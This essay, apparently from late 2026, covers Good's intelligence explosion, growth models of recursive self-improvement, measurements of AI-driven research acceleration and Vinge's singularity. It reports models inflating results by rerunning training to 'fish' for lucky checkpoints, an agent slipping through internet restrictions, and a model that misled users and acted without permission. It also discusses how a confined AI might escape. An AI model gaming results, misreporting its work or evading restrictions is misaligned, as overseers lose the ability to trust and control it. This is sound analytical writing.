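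He gave no calculation for this, and other figures in his paper give reason to doubt it. He guessed that a well-designed machine with a billion components might be as good as a carelessly designed one with ten trillion. If design can make a ten-thousandfold difference, nobody can say how much doubling the number of components would help. He also mentioned that whales have about three times as many neurons as people and suggested that some whales might be ultraintelligent, but it is more likely that extra neurons are not enough.

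Good could have given Bowden a better answer based on speed, because no amount of money would produce a child who thinks as fast as a machine might. He expected electronic components to work about a million times as fast as neurons. The brain's parallel working would cancel much of that advantage, but if a machine no cleverer than a person still thought a hundred times as fast, it would do a century's thinking in a year.

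### What the machine would be worth

Since the machine would be so expensive, Good tried to put a value on it. C. F. Carter had estimated that the economist John Maynard Keynes was worth at least £100,000 million to the world. Good made this amount a unit, the keynes, and suggested it might not be extravagant to value an ultraintelligent machine at a megakeynes, or a million times as much. That is £100,000 million million, or about £30 million for every person then alive.

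He doubted that anyone would spend more than a millikeynes, or £100 million. The simulated brain, at a hundred billion dollars, would have cost about 360 times as much at the exchange rate of the day. But if success is worth a megakeynes, a simple expected-value calculation justifies spending a millikeynes even if the chance of success is only slightly better than one in a billion.

Good attached a condition to his valuation that invalidates this calculation. He wrote that "the sign is uncertain", because the human race might become redundant. If a working machine is equally likely to be worth plus or minus a megakeynes, its expected value is zero and the investors should expect to lose their money. At odds of 60 to 40 in favour, its expected value is a fifth of a megakeynes, and at 40 to 60 it is a loss of the same size. Good did not estimate the odds, so an investor could not tell from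 the size of the prize whether the machine was worth funding. He also asked whether such a machine could feel pain, and whether its owners should dismantle it when it became obsolete.

### The forecasts

In his IBM lecture, Good guessed that a really useful artificial brain would take 20 years to develop, give or take a factor of 1.5, which means between 1972 and 1988. This assumed that people would develop one within a hundred years, which he thought more likely than not. In 1962 he guessed, "for what it is worth", that the explosion would come in 1978. By 1965 he was more cautious and wrote only that an ultraintelligent machine was "more probable than not" within the twentieth century.

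Good was also too optimistic about how fast computers would run. According to the IEEE Computer Society, he expected in 1962 that they would reach ten billion pulses a second by 1978. Ordinary processors still run at only about half that rate. Computers have gained most of their recent power by doing more things at once, which Good also recommended.

Nobody built an ultraintelligent machine in the twentieth century. Good's definition is so demanding that even the best language models of late 2026 don't meet it. They surpass nearly everyone at some intellectual activities, but they can't yet do the jobs of Epoch AI's staff better than the staff can.

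### Does human survival depend on it?

Good opens his 1965 paper by stating that human survival depends on the early construction of an ultraintelligent machine. He hardly argues for this claim, though he does write that the machine would give the human race a good chance of surviving indefinitely. He also writes that machines might solve the problems created by "microbes and men", as well as the social problems that the machines themselves create.

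The documentary filmmaker James Barrat suggests in *Why a superintelligent machine may be the last thing we ever invent*, an excerpt from his book *Our Final Invention*, that Good may have been thinking machines could help save the world from nuclear war in the early 1960s, as they had helped save Britain at Bletchley Park. The dates fit the paper's opening sentence quite well, since Good gave the first of the talks behind the paper in October 1962, the month of the Cuban Missile Crisis. But Barrat also presents the crises of the 1960s as a possible source of the explosion idea itself, which Good had already put to IBM in 1958.

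A serious danger of nuclear war would not by itself justify the claim, because the machine might be dangerous too. Suppose humanity runs a 1 per cent risk of destroying itself every year, and an ultraintelligent machine would remove this risk unless it destroyed humanity first. Waiting thirty years to build it would then carry a 26 per cent risk of extinction. If the machine is equally dangerous whenever people build it, they should build it at once. But suppose building it now carries a 40 per cent risk of extinction, and thirty years of research would cut this to 10 per cent. People would then have a 60 per cent chance of surviving if they built it now and about 67 per cent if they waited.

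Whether Good was right to say "early" therefore depends on how much safer a delay would make the machine, which he did not discuss. He did, however, propose an association to deal with the dangers in *Some future social repercussions of computers* (1970).

Towards the end of his life, Good changed his mind. In 1998 the IEEE Computer Society gave him its Computer Pioneer Award and asked him for a biography, which he wrote in the third person, but nobody read it out at the ceremony. After his death in 2009, his longtime assistant, Leslie Pendleton, gave Barrat a copy. In it, Good said he had written the opening sentence during the Cold War and now suspected that "extinction" should replace "survival". He thought international competition would make it impossible to stop the machines from taking over, and he compared people to lemmings.

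This is a few sentences in an unpublished note, and "suspects" is a cautious word. It also does not refute the explosion argument, since machines would have to become very capable before they could take over. Good had lost his optimism about rivalry between countries. In 1962 he had imagined an American and a Russian machine meeting at a summit conference, deciding to merge into a single machine, and perhaps bringing about world government.

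## Whether machine self-improvement speeds up or stalls

Good's argument for an intelligence explosion leaves open how much better each machine would be than the one that designed it, and how long each would take to build. Those two quantities determine whether repeated improvement, which researchers now call recursive self-improvement (RSI), speeds up or stalls.

### A growth equation

Let I be the capability of machines that do the research on better machines. The simplest model of the loop is

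dI/dt = kI^p

The left-hand side is the speed at which capability rises. The constant k sets the initial pace, and p measures the returns to capability, meaning how much a better machine speeds up further improvement. If p is zero, a better machine does this research no faster than a worse one. Starting from I = 1, with k = 0.1 a year, capability grows like this:

| p | After 5 years | After 9 years | After 10 years | After 20 years |
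|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.56 | 2.10 | 2.25 | 4 |
| 1 | 1.65 | 2.46 | 2.72 | 7.39 |
| 1.5 | 1.78 | 3.31 | 4 | unbounded |
| 2 | 2 | 10 | unbounded | |

With p = 1, growth is exponential and capability doubles every 6.9 years. With p = 0.5, each doubling takes about 1.4 times as long as the one before. With p = 2, the first doubling takes five years and each later one takes half as long as the one before, so capability becomes infinite after ten years. No real machine can become infinitely capable, so the equation must fail before then, when something it leaves out, such as a shortage of chips, stops the growth.

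Machines improve machines in every row of the table, but the percentage growth rate keeps rising only if p is above 1. It is hardly possible to tell from early measurements which row applies, because after five years the highest and lowest figures differ by less than 30 per cent, and nobody can measure machine capability that precisely. Doubling times are more informative, because they shrink when p is above 1. But they also shrink when k rises, and k covers everything except the machines' own ability, including the number of human researchers, the money for chips and lucky discoveries.

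Ray Solomonoff, an American mathematician who took part in the 1956 Dartmouth workshop that gave artificial intelligence its name, published a model of this kind in *The Time Scale of Artificial Intelligence* (1985). He made three assumptions:

1. The computing power that a dollar buys grows by a percentage proportional to the size of the computer science community.
2. Once machines match human computer scientists, people spend a fixed sum every year on machines that join this community.
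3. As computing gets cheaper, the same sum buys more of them.

With x for computing power per dollar and C for the effective size of the community, this becomes

dx/dt = A × C × x and dC/dt = R × x

where A is the productivity of the researchers and R depends on the yearly spending. Once machines far outnumber people, C grows in proportion to the square root of x. The first equation then turns into the growth equation with p = 1.5.

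If the human community on its own doubles computing power per dollar every two years, and the first year's spending adds machines worth 1 per cent of that community, the model reaches infinity after twelve and a half years. Ten times the spending shortens this to about seven years. Solomonoff called this moment the "infinity point", and knew that an infinity in an equation usually means its assumptions have broken down.

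His first assumption looks the most doubtful, because research productivity has fallen. The number of researchers working to keep up Moore's law doubled about four times while the number of components on a chip doubled some 22 times, so each doubling of components required only about 14 per cent more researchers. Including that decline in Solomonoff's model lowers p from 1.5 to about 1.4, which still produces runaway growth. For growth to become merely exponential, productivity would have to fall fast enough that each doubling of computing power doubled the number of researchers needed.

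Solomonoff's model also leaves out factories and experiments. It turns money into machines at once and thought directly into better computers.

### Do better machines design better ones in proportion?

The philosopher David Chalmers rebuilt Good's argument in *The Singularity* (2010). He used "AI" for a machine of human-level intelligence, "AI+" for one more intelligent than any person, and "AI++" for one as far above the most intelligent person as that person is above a mouse. His premises were:

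1. There will be AI before long.
2. If there is AI, there will be AI+ soon after.
3. If there is AI+, there will be AI++ soon after.

Each of Chalmers's premises holds only if no "defeater" intervenes, such as a war or a decision not to build the machines. He used "before long" to mean within centuries and "soon after" to mean within decades, so his version of the argument is much more cautious than Good's.

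The second premise requires an extendible method, which is a way of making intelligence that people can improve to make greater intelligence. Human reproduction, the method Bowden mentioned, does not meet this requirement. Training language models has met it so far, since developers have repeatedly produced better models by using more data and computing power.

Chalmers's third premise depended on what he called the proportionality thesis, that a gain in intelligence brings a proportionate gain in the ability to design intelligent systems. If every machine designs a successor 10 per cent better than itself, the fiftieth successor is about 117 times as capable as the first machine. If the gain instead halves each time, from 10 per cent to 5 to 2.5 and so on, no successor will ever be more than about 21 per cent better than the first. Chalmers recognised that an opponent could attack his argument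 by disputing this thesis.

Even with proportionality, the pace depends on how long each generation takes. If every generation takes a year, growth is exponential. If machines that are twice as capable also finish the next design in half the time, capability grows at a rate proportional to its square, so p is 2. Chalmers described such a "speed explosion", in which designers double the speed of their processors in two years, move onto the faster processors, and need only one year for the next doubling and six months for the one after. All the doublings would fit within four years if manufacturing the new processors caused no delay.

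In *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (2013), Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, looked to history for evidence about the returns on self-improvement. He compared self-improvement to a nuclear chain reaction. In the first reactor, in 1942, each neutron produced on average 1.0006 neutrons in the next generation. At that rate, the number of neutrons grows about 400-fold in 10,000 generations, but at 0.9994 it shrinks to about 1/400 of the original number. A machine whose improvements nearly sustain themselves might therefore look unimpressive shortly before it starts to improve rapidly.

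Yudkowsky's main evidence came from human evolution. A human brain is only three or four times the size of a chimpanzee's and has much the same layout, but humans have built cities and spacecraft. Evolution did not take longer and longer over each further step, so he saw no sign that the returns to better brains were falling steeply. He also argued that the history of technology is a poor guide to self-improvement because human researchers have always thought at the same speed. Research productivity might be quite different if the researchers ran on the chips they were improving.

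The evidence from evolution is weaker than it appears. Humans owe much of their advantage to language, which lets each generation start with what earlier ones learned. Gaining the ability to accumulate knowledge may have been a very large improvement that can happen only once, and language models already start with a vast store of human writing. Yudkowsky presented his paper as a call for better models of self-improvement, and he was right that the question needed to be studied quantitatively.

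### Harder ideas and slower steps

In *Against the Singularity Hypothesis* (2024), the philosopher David Thorstad argued that predicting sustained acceleration, until machines are orders of magnitude more intelligent than people, requires exceptionally good evidence. He thought the support for this prediction was weak and gave several reasons to expect the opposite: good ideas get harder to find, a process can go no faster than its slowest essential step, and energy and materials are limited. He added that large increases in computing power have often brought modest gains in performance. Chess programs, for example, have needed exponentially more computing power for steady rating gains.

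The chess example is more damaging on some scales than on others. A player rated 400 points above an opponent should score about ten times as much as that opponent. If a program gains 400 rating points every decade, its rating therefore grows linearly, while its odds against a fixed opponent grow exponentially. For self-improvement, the useful scale is the amount of research a machine can do, which a chess rating doesn't measure.

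*Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), by Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson, deals more directly with the growing difficulty of finding new ideas. It considers a company whose AI systems do all its research while its stock of chips stays the same. Doubling the software's efficiency lets the company run twice as many artificial researchers on those chips, but ideas get harder to find as research proceeds. The outcome depends on r, the number of times software efficiency doubles each time cumulative research effort doubles. In the growth equation, p equals 2 − 1/r, so progress accelerates if r is above 1.

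In *How Quick and Big Would a Software Intelligence Explosion Be?* (2025), Davidson and Tom Houlden estimated a median r of about 1.2, with a plausible range from 0.4 to 3.6. This corresponds to a median p of about 1.2 and a range from −0.5 to 1.7. Davidson and Houlden estimated about a 60 per cent chance that full automation would compress more than three years of progress into less than one, and about a 20 per cent chance that it would compress more than ten. They acknowledged that much of this is informed guesswork, and the range for r includes both an explosion and a stall.

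Their answer to Thorstad works less well against his point about the slowest step. AI researchers test ideas by training models, so even a brilliant machine may have to wait for chips. In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), Parker Whitfill and Cheryl Wu used figures from leading AI companies to estimate how easily research labour can replace computing power. In one version of their model, labour replaces it easily, but in another, which allows for the growing size of frontier experiments, extra labour is almost useless without extra computing power. Both versions use the same small set of data, which is not enough to show which is right.

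Tasks that machines do badly can also slow self-improvement. If a researcher spends half her time writing code and AI makes that part instantaneous, she works at most twice as fast. According to Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* (2026), OpenAI said in September that it expected tasks that resist automation to take up a growing share of its researchers' work, and computing power to matter more as other bottlenecks eased.

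### Longer tasks

METR, a nonprofit in Berkeley that evaluates AI models, tracks their progress by their time horizon, the length of task they can complete with a 50% success rate. It measures a task's length by how long skilled people take to do it. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) found in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that time horizons on mostly software tasks were doubling about every 3.6 months, or tenfold a year. The best public model had a time horizon of about an hour in March 2025 and up to 27 hours in November 2026, with the later figure measured on a newer and harder set of tasks.

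This is extraordinarily fast, but the growth equation gives a constant doubling time, however short, when p = 1. *METR Time Horizons*, a post about an earlier update, had already put growth at about ten times a year, compared with roughly three times before 2024, so the clear change came in 2024. Epoch AI found that this change seemed to coincide with the first reasoning models, which learn by trial and error on problems whose answers a computer can check. A new training method can raise k even if no machine has improved itself. The post predicted that growth would slow in 2026 or 2027, once this kind of training took up a sizeable share of the computing budget, but by November that had not happened.

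In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) reran the analysis to allow for uncertainty in how long the tasks take people. The doubling time changed by less than 10 per cent in every version, but a plausible systematic error could change the horizons themselves by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, so a 27-hour horizon could be anywhere from 12 to 62 hours. ErnestScribbler could not test whether METR had used more skilled people on the harder tasks, which might affect the doubling time too.

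Models also do much better when a computer can check the answer. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR asked models to design new tests of AI, and its staff found none of them useful. Designing good tests is a routine part of AI research, so a high score on programming tasks leaves much of the self-improvement loop unexamined.

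OpenAI has measured how its coding agents, models that work through a task by themselves, do on its researchers' own assignments. OpenAI's *Research acceleration*, published in November 2026, gives these estimates of the share they completed without help:

| Kind of task | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 to 4 hours of human work | 23% | 46% |
| 4 to 8 hours of human work | 13% | 35% |

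Agents' success varied with the kind of work. They completed 79 per cent of tasks to monitor training runs, 35 per cent of tasks to launch them, and 25 per cent of tasks to write the code that runs finished models.

If agents complete a little under half of tasks lasting two to four hours, their time horizon on this work is around three hours, about a ninth of METR's highest figure. Naam uses such data in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* to argue that forecasters have badly overestimated what AI can do in practice, and that the gap is widening. METR's tasks come with clear instructions and a definite test of success, while a real assignment may depend on undocumented code or on what a colleague meant. OpenAI's figures are more relevant for judging a loop of self-improvement. They are also rising quickly, although OpenAI warned that part of the rise may come from researchers choosing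 different tasks to delegate.

An agent saves less time than its success rate suggests because somebody has to find its failures. Suppose an agent completes a three-hour task 46 per cent of the time. If a researcher spends half an hour checking each result and does the failed tasks herself, she needs about two hours and seven minutes on average, so she works 1.4 times as fast. If checking takes an hour and a half, she would on average finish sooner by doing the task herself from the start. Checking can therefore be a bottleneck even when the agent is free to use.

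### Inventing a training method

Finishing an assignment is easier than deciding what to try. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes a test by Epoch AI of whether models can carry out a whole research project. Epoch asked each model to invent a way to improve a language model after its initial training, with 3,000 hours of graphics processor time and no internet access. For comparison, Epoch used Self-Distillation Policy Optimization, a recent technique in which a model learns from its own mistakes. Neither of the two models in the main test had seen the paper describing it.

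OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 35 per cent of the human method's gain on a generous reading, but its technique made training much slower, and the figure falls to 15 per cent after accounting for this. Even that gain seems to have come from copying older methods. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 devised a technique that did not improve performance.

Both models exaggerated their results by repeating nearly identical training runs so that chance would produce a good score, and their records show that they knew this would inflate the results. Fable 5 described its repeats as "purely to fish for better checkpoints", meaning saved versions of the model that happened to score well. Even with a useless method, the best of twenty runs will on average score almost two standard deviations above a typical run. Owen and Bye had to check every result by hand, which removes much of the benefit of automating the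 research.

Implementing the human technique was difficult even for two newer models whose training data probably included the paper. GPT-6 Astra did best, partly rebuilding the technique. Fable 5.1 tried to implement it but gave up after several failed experiments.

The comparison is harsh in one respect, because Epoch chose a technique that had worked, and most human teams given the same budget would also fail to find one as good. The test covers a single problem, and developers have since released better models. Still, it is good evidence that in October 2026 AI could not yet carry out the cycle of self-improvement without people.

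People still supplied most of the ideas behind OpenAI's newest models. Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la mitad de las tareas de investigación* (2026) describes interviews in which the researchers who did the initial training of GPT-6 Astra credited people with every central idea. For GPT-6.2 Astra, some said they worked out ideas in conversation with Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, and one credited Codex with key insights. Researchers who worked on later training and safety monitoring still credited people with all the ideas they named.

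### Twice the old pace, with or without a loop

Machines can speed up AI research without doing it alone. METR staff spent eleven weeks in 2026 studying internal data at Anthropic and interviewing its researchers. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) estimated that the company's progress on well-specified tasks was about twice as fast as it had been from March 2024 to October 2025, though METR would not have been surprised by 1.3 or 3 times. METR guessed that AI caused about 80 per cent of the acceleration, which implies that progress without AI assistance would have been about 1.2 times as fast as in the earlier period.

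The main evidence that METR could publish was an index of benchmark scores for Anthropic's models, which had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before. Other reasonable analyses gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9, and including other developers' models gave 1.4. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, the blogger thezvi points out that the record of public models alone could still be read as a single jump followed by a return to the old pace, though the unreleased models make that reading much harder to support.

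Outsiders can't check most of the argument because Anthropic redacted the majority of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish defended the redactions in a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), saying the details could show competitors how to go faster. He agreed with many of METR's conclusions but found it hard to say exactly how much AI was speeding up the research. Ajeya Cotra of METR said in Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) that the debate urgently needed far more concrete evidence.

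Anthropic had also reported that its staff merged eight times as much code a day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021 to 2024. Kwa (2026), a researcher at METR, put this figure into several economic models. If the code is as good as before, all of them imply that AI more than doubled a researcher's output. If code were useful only in fixed proportion to other work, and researchers used to spend half their time on each, they could use at most twice as much code, however fast AI wrote it. But the code may now be less valuable. One commenter on Kwa's post described testing many more product ideas than before but finding good ones only about as often. Others at METR disagree with Kwa's conclusion.

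The acceleration looks milder at OpenAI. The Russian site iXBT reported in *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026) that the company's best models had gained 16.4 points a year since August 2025 on its internal version of an index by Epoch AI. That is about 17 per cent more than Epoch's own estimate of 14 points a year for leading models since late 2024. The two figures cover different models and periods, and both could be right if AI helps Anthropic more. In a survey of 101 OpenAI staff, the median respondent would have given up 40 per cent of the team's members to keep the agents for three months. Taken literally, this means that 60 per cent of the team with agents would be as productive as the whole team without them, a gain of about two-thirds per person.

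Even a real doubling of the pace of progress does not establish a self-sustaining loop, because faster growth in spending could account for much of it. Todd, in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, calculates that the revenue of leading AI companies rose 3.2 times in 2024 and 4.7 times in 2025, and was growing at eight times a year in 2026. If research spending grew at the same rate as revenue, it doubled about 1.7 times in 2024 and was on pace to double three times in 2026. If every doubling brings the same gain in capability, progress would be nearly 1.8 times as fast in 2026 as in 2024, even if no AI had done any research.

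METR was confident that faster growth in the computing power used for training had not caused the acceleration at Anthropic, but it thought causes other than AI had probably played a large part in late 2025. Money also pays for experiments, data and staff, and it creates its own loop when better models bring in revenue that buys the chips for the next ones. That loop depends on customers and chip factories, and it cannot keep its present pace for long, because revenue that grew eightfold every year would be 512 times as large after three years.

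AI assistance could also double the pace once and then add nothing more. In the growth equation, k would double and p would stay the same. A self-sustaining explosion requires each generation of machines to increase the speed-up enough to offset the growing difficulty of the research. The best test would hold money, computing power and staff constant and measure how much each new model shortened the work on the next. No company has a commercial reason to run this test, so researchers have to infer the answer from records in which all of these inputs grew as the models improved. Those records make a self-improvement loop considerably more plausible than it was in 2024. METR saw no bottleneck that would clearly stop progress at Anthropic within twelve months, although its view of the bottlenecks changed several times during the investigation.

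### Institutions and the pace of change

In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) expect AI to transform society, but at a pace that depends more on how quickly people and organisations change than on how capable the machines become. In an earlier essay, *AI as Normal Technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor distinguish between inventing AI methods, building applications and adopting them, which each happen at their own speed. They expect large economic and social effects to take decades.

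If a new drug takes twelve years, two for design and ten for trials, approval and manufacture, a machine that designed it in an afternoon would shorten the process by only a sixth. Hospitals would then have to train staff and persuade insurers to pay for the drug. A more capable machine might plan better trials, but researchers would still have to wait to see whether patients recovered or relapsed, and a regulator might reasonably hesitate to approve a drug based only on a machine's predictions.

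This account is persuasive for hospitals, schools and courts, but less so for the companies that build AI, which have fewer rules to follow and strong reasons to change quickly. Between May and October 2026, the time agents worked each day for each OpenAI researcher rose from half a working day to 5.7 working days. An organisation that can reorganise its work that fast will not slow a software loop by much, although it still needs chip factories, power stations and permission to build data centres.

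Good's claim about machines and Kapoor and his co-authors' claim about society could therefore both be true. A company might build machines far better than its own staff at designing machines while doctors kept treating most patients as they had the year before.

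## Vinge's singularity

Vernor Vinge thought that the arrival of greater-than-human intelligence would end the human era, perhaps within a month or two, or even a day or two.

Vinge first published the idea in January 1983, in an opinion column for *Omni* magazine. According to the Historical Dictionary of Science Fiction's *Singularity* entry, he compared the coming change to "the knotted space-time at the center of a black hole". He added that science fiction writers were already troubled by it, because they could no longer extrapolate realistically to an interstellar future.

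Ten years later, Vinge developed the argument in a paper for a symposium sponsored by NASA. *Whole Earth Review* printed a slightly changed version that winter. In *Technological Singularity*, Vinge (1993) credited the mathematician John von Neumann with using the word in the 1950s, but thought von Neumann had meant ordinary technical progress that kept accelerating. For Vinge, the essence of the singularity was superhuman intelligence. He later explained that by "singularity" he meant a place where a smooth, simple model fails and people need a more complicated one. Unlike the infinity point in Solomonoff's equations, it doesn't require anything to become infinite.

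Good's explosion follows from machines designing machines. Vinge gave a more general reason to expect rapid progress. Animals adapt mainly through natural selection, which tests each change on living creatures. People can imagine the results of an action before taking it, so they solve many problems thousands of times faster than natural selection does. Vinge thought that machines running such simulations much faster would leave people as far behind as people have left other animals. This works only for things that a mind can simulate accurately, and drug trials are still necessary because nobody can yet simulate a patient well enough to replace them.

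### Four routes and thirty years

Vinge listed four ways in which superhuman intelligence might arrive:

1. Developers build computers that are "awake" and superhumanly intelligent.
2. A large computer network "wakes up", together with its users.
3. The links between people and computers become so close that the users count as superhumanly intelligent.
4. Biologists find ways to improve the human intellect.

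Vinge was more confident in his forecast because he saw several routes to superhuman intelligence, and one might succeed where another failed. But the first three all depend on better hardware, so they could easily fail together.

Hardware had improved so steadily that Vinge expected superhuman intelligence within thirty years. The writer Charles Platt had pointed out that AI enthusiasts had already been making claims like this for thirty years, so Vinge gave specific dates, saying he would be surprised if it happened before 2005 or after 2030.

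The main uncertainty was how much computing a brain does. At a 1992 workshop held by Thinking Machines Corporation, a supercomputer maker, most participants thought hardware would match the brain in ten to forty years. One minority thought the largest computers were already within a factor of a thousand of the brain's power, while another thought they might be ten billion times too weak. If computing power doubled every two years, a thousandfold gap would close in about 2012 and a ten-billionfold gap in about 2058, almost three decades after Vinge's deadline. Vinge also expected many false starts with software, so he thought machines would become self-aware only after their hardware was well ahead of the brain.

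### A glut of riches

Vinge expected that if superhuman minds never arrived, there would be a "glut of technical riches" that went unabsorbed. The novelist Bruce Sterling replied, in a 2004 talk that Paton quotes, that this sounded like a great description of the present.

Vinge (2007) returned to the subject in *What If the Singularity Does NOT Happen*, where he described what he called Edelson's Law, that the number of important insights people fail to have is growing exponentially. He blamed the speed of technical progress and the failure of "merely human minds" to keep up. Nobody can count insights that no one has had, but Swanson's unconnected literatures suggest how the law might work. If the number of specialties doubles every fifteen years, the number of pairs of specialties quadruples in that time, so the number of possible missed connections doubles every seven and a half years.

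Lem feared that science would run out of researchers, while Vinge thought that existing researchers were already falling behind the growth of knowledge. Superhuman minds would be able to absorb this knowledge, but people might understand no more than before.

He also took seriously the possibility that such minds would never arrive. In 1998 he proposed "Murphy's Counterpoint to Moore's Law", which held that the effectiveness of software grows only with the logarithm of hardware power. Each thousandfold improvement in hardware would then make software better by the same amount. He didn't claim this was true, and admitted he hadn't defined effectiveness. He suggested watching how programmers worked. If they kept engineering their systems piece by piece, he would bet on stagnation. If they turned to unpredictable, more biological methods, he thought the singularity was probably on its way, and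 that in ten or fifteen years people might describe the most powerful systems in animal terms.

That was an excellent guess. Neural networks, which developers train instead of programming step by step, began to win image-recognition contests in 2012. The Counterpoint was also partly right. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* notes that each step up in AI capability still requires multiplying the computing power used. Developers have kept improving AI because they could pay for that computing power.

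In the 2007 talk, Vinge described how stagnation might reinforce itself. Large software projects would fail so badly that customers would stop buying faster computers. Manufacturers would then slow their improvements, and Moore's law would end before it reached any physical limit. He imagined elderly nerds in retirement homes in 2040 asking where the singularity was. After that, he saw three possible futures: a return to the threat of nuclear war, a long golden age with a smaller population, or repeated collapses and recoveries. He found the collapses much more plausible than the golden age. He still considered the singularity the most likely outcome if there was no catastrophe.

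### Would the future be unknowable?

Vinge sometimes stated his claim about prediction very strongly. Elon University cites an interview in which he said things are "completely unknowable beyond that point". In 2007 he wrote that people could no more imagine what lay beyond the singularity than a flatworm could imagine opera.

Robin Hanson, an economist then at Berkeley, thought that such language stopped clever people from thinking. In September 1998 he organised a public debate, which he introduces in *A Critical Discussion of Vinge's Singularity Concept* (Hanson, 1998). He invited I. J. Good, among others. Hanson argued that a creature with human-level understanding could grasp higher levels at least in a general way, though perhaps slowly. A flatworm can't understand opera because, unlike people, it can't think abstractly at all.

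Vinge admitted that he had no decisive answer. He had even begun to find a more moderate view plausible, that the conscious part of a superhuman mind might be no deeper than a person but would draw on extraordinarily good intuition. He restated his position: people could plausibly create superhuman intelligence if progress continued for a few more years, and the progress it brought would be "qualitatively less understandable" than earlier advances.

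In a selection of messages from the debate (Finney, Hanson and colleagues, 1998), the programmer Hal Finney argued that people might be able to predict the few things about superhuman minds that mattered to them. He pointed out that butterflies know nothing about human society, but they correctly treat people as large animals to avoid. Cockroaches do very well out of living with us. But such predictions might not keep people safe, because a butterfly that avoids people still has no defence against a farmer who ploughs up its meadow.

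In *Singularity*, Hanson (1998) accepted the milder wording in a message to the discussion list and turned to the speed of progress. He observed that progress had accelerated for a hundred thousand years although human brains had not become faster, and that computers had become vastly faster over the previous century without speeding up progress much. Finney replied that computers might have been doing too small a share of the world's thinking to matter. Vinge did not pursue the point, and Hanson eventually gave up, saying "O.K. Uncle" and complaining that Vinge seemed to mean only that big changes would come with superhumans.

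Hanson was right about the strong claim. If nothing beyond the singularity could be known, people would have no reason to prefer one way of reaching it to another, yet Vinge urged them to choose the starting conditions carefully. The milder claim is reasonable but gives little information about when the change would come or how fast. In September 1998 Vinge considered a very sudden singularity most likely. He thought the second most likely outcome was that there would be no singularity, because nobody would have learned to manage complex software.

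### The forecast in December 2026

The period in which Vinge forecast the singularity ends in four years. In 2007 he defined the singularity as the creation of beings who surpass people "in every intellectual and creative dimension". The models that Epoch AI tested in November fell well short of that.

Many forecasters nevertheless expect something close to what Vinge predicted, within his range of dates. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz puts the chance that AI will fully automate AI research in 2027 at somewhat under half, and says he would be surprised, though not shocked, if nothing close to it had arrived by the end of 2028. A machine that automated AI research might still be worse than people at other work, but automating the research would be a plausible way to close that gap. Good's guess of 1978 was wrong by decades, but Vinge's looks remarkably good for one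 made in 1993, when few researchers expected anything of the kind so soon.

His four routes also turned out to be connected. Language models belong to the first route, but developers trained them on text people had written and put on the internet, the network Vinge had in mind for the second. The internet itself never became intelligent, but developers could not have built the models without it.

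It is still unclear whether the change will be sudden. In *Talk for Accelerating Change 2005, September 2005*, Vinge (2005) described a "soft takeoff" that would take years, and whose beginning and end people might argue about. Someone could claim that such a takeoff has already begun, since AI now does part of the work of improving AI. Vinge expected a fast transition but hoped for a slow one, which he thought would be far safer.

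### Locked rooms and built-in rules

The engineer Eric Drexler had proposed confining superhuman machines so that people could examine their results safely. Vinge considered this impractical. He asked readers to imagine being locked in a house by masters who thought a million times more slowly than they did. One minute for the masters would feel like almost two years to the prisoner, which would be ample time to find a way out.

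Extra thinking time alone may not be enough for a confined AI to escape, as one of Vinge's examples suggests. He doubted that a dog's mind running at high speed would reach any human insight in a thousand years. He called a faster human mind "weakly superhuman" and a qualitatively better one "strongly superhuman", and he thought the second would be much harder to imagine. A weakly superhuman AI might find that there was no way out. But the people confining it would have to leave no gaps, and they would also want to use its answers, so they would have to let some information out.

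Developers have found even ordinary confinement difficult. Mowshowitz's blog post *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned* quotes a report that OpenAI paused training of its most capable models in autumn 2026 after an agent used a gap in the company's internet restrictions to consult a public chatbot. The gap already existed, so the agent didn't need superhuman intelligence to get through it.

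The other approach is to build rules into the machine's mind. Vinge argued that any rules strict enough to work would make a machine clearly less able than one without them, so competition would favour the more dangerous kind. OpenAI's experience the same autumn was evidence against this. It cancelled the release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which was more inclined than its predecessor to mislead users about what it had done and to act without permission. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said the model would not have been good for users. People generally want a machine that tells them the truth and stays within its instructions, so some rules make it more useful. Vinge's trade-off still applies when a customer wants what a rule forbids, or doesn't want to wait for the machine to ask permission.

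### Amplifying people instead

Vinge hoped to find a safer route in intelligence amplification, his term for using computers to raise human ability, much as Engelbart had proposed. He thought it would probably be easier than pure AI, because evolution had already solved the hardest problems in building a human mind. He reckoned that a person with a doctorate and a good workstation could already get top marks in any written intelligence test.

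Vinge wanted decision-support programs that took guidance from their users as well as giving it, and computer networks that made a team more effective than its members. He thought a direct link to the brain would help stroke victims even if it carried only 100 bits a second, which is about twelve letters a second, close to the pace of ordinary speech. He also proposed giving developing animal embryos access to simulated neural structures, to see whether they grew up with new senses or abilities.

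Another idea was to let teams of people and computers enter chess tournaments. Garry Kasparov, then the world's top-rated player, tried a version of this in 1998, and for some years a good player could improve on a program's choices. Chess programs have since become so strong that a human partner adds almost nothing. Amplification may therefore keep people involved only for a while, unless engineers can improve the human partner as quickly as the machine.

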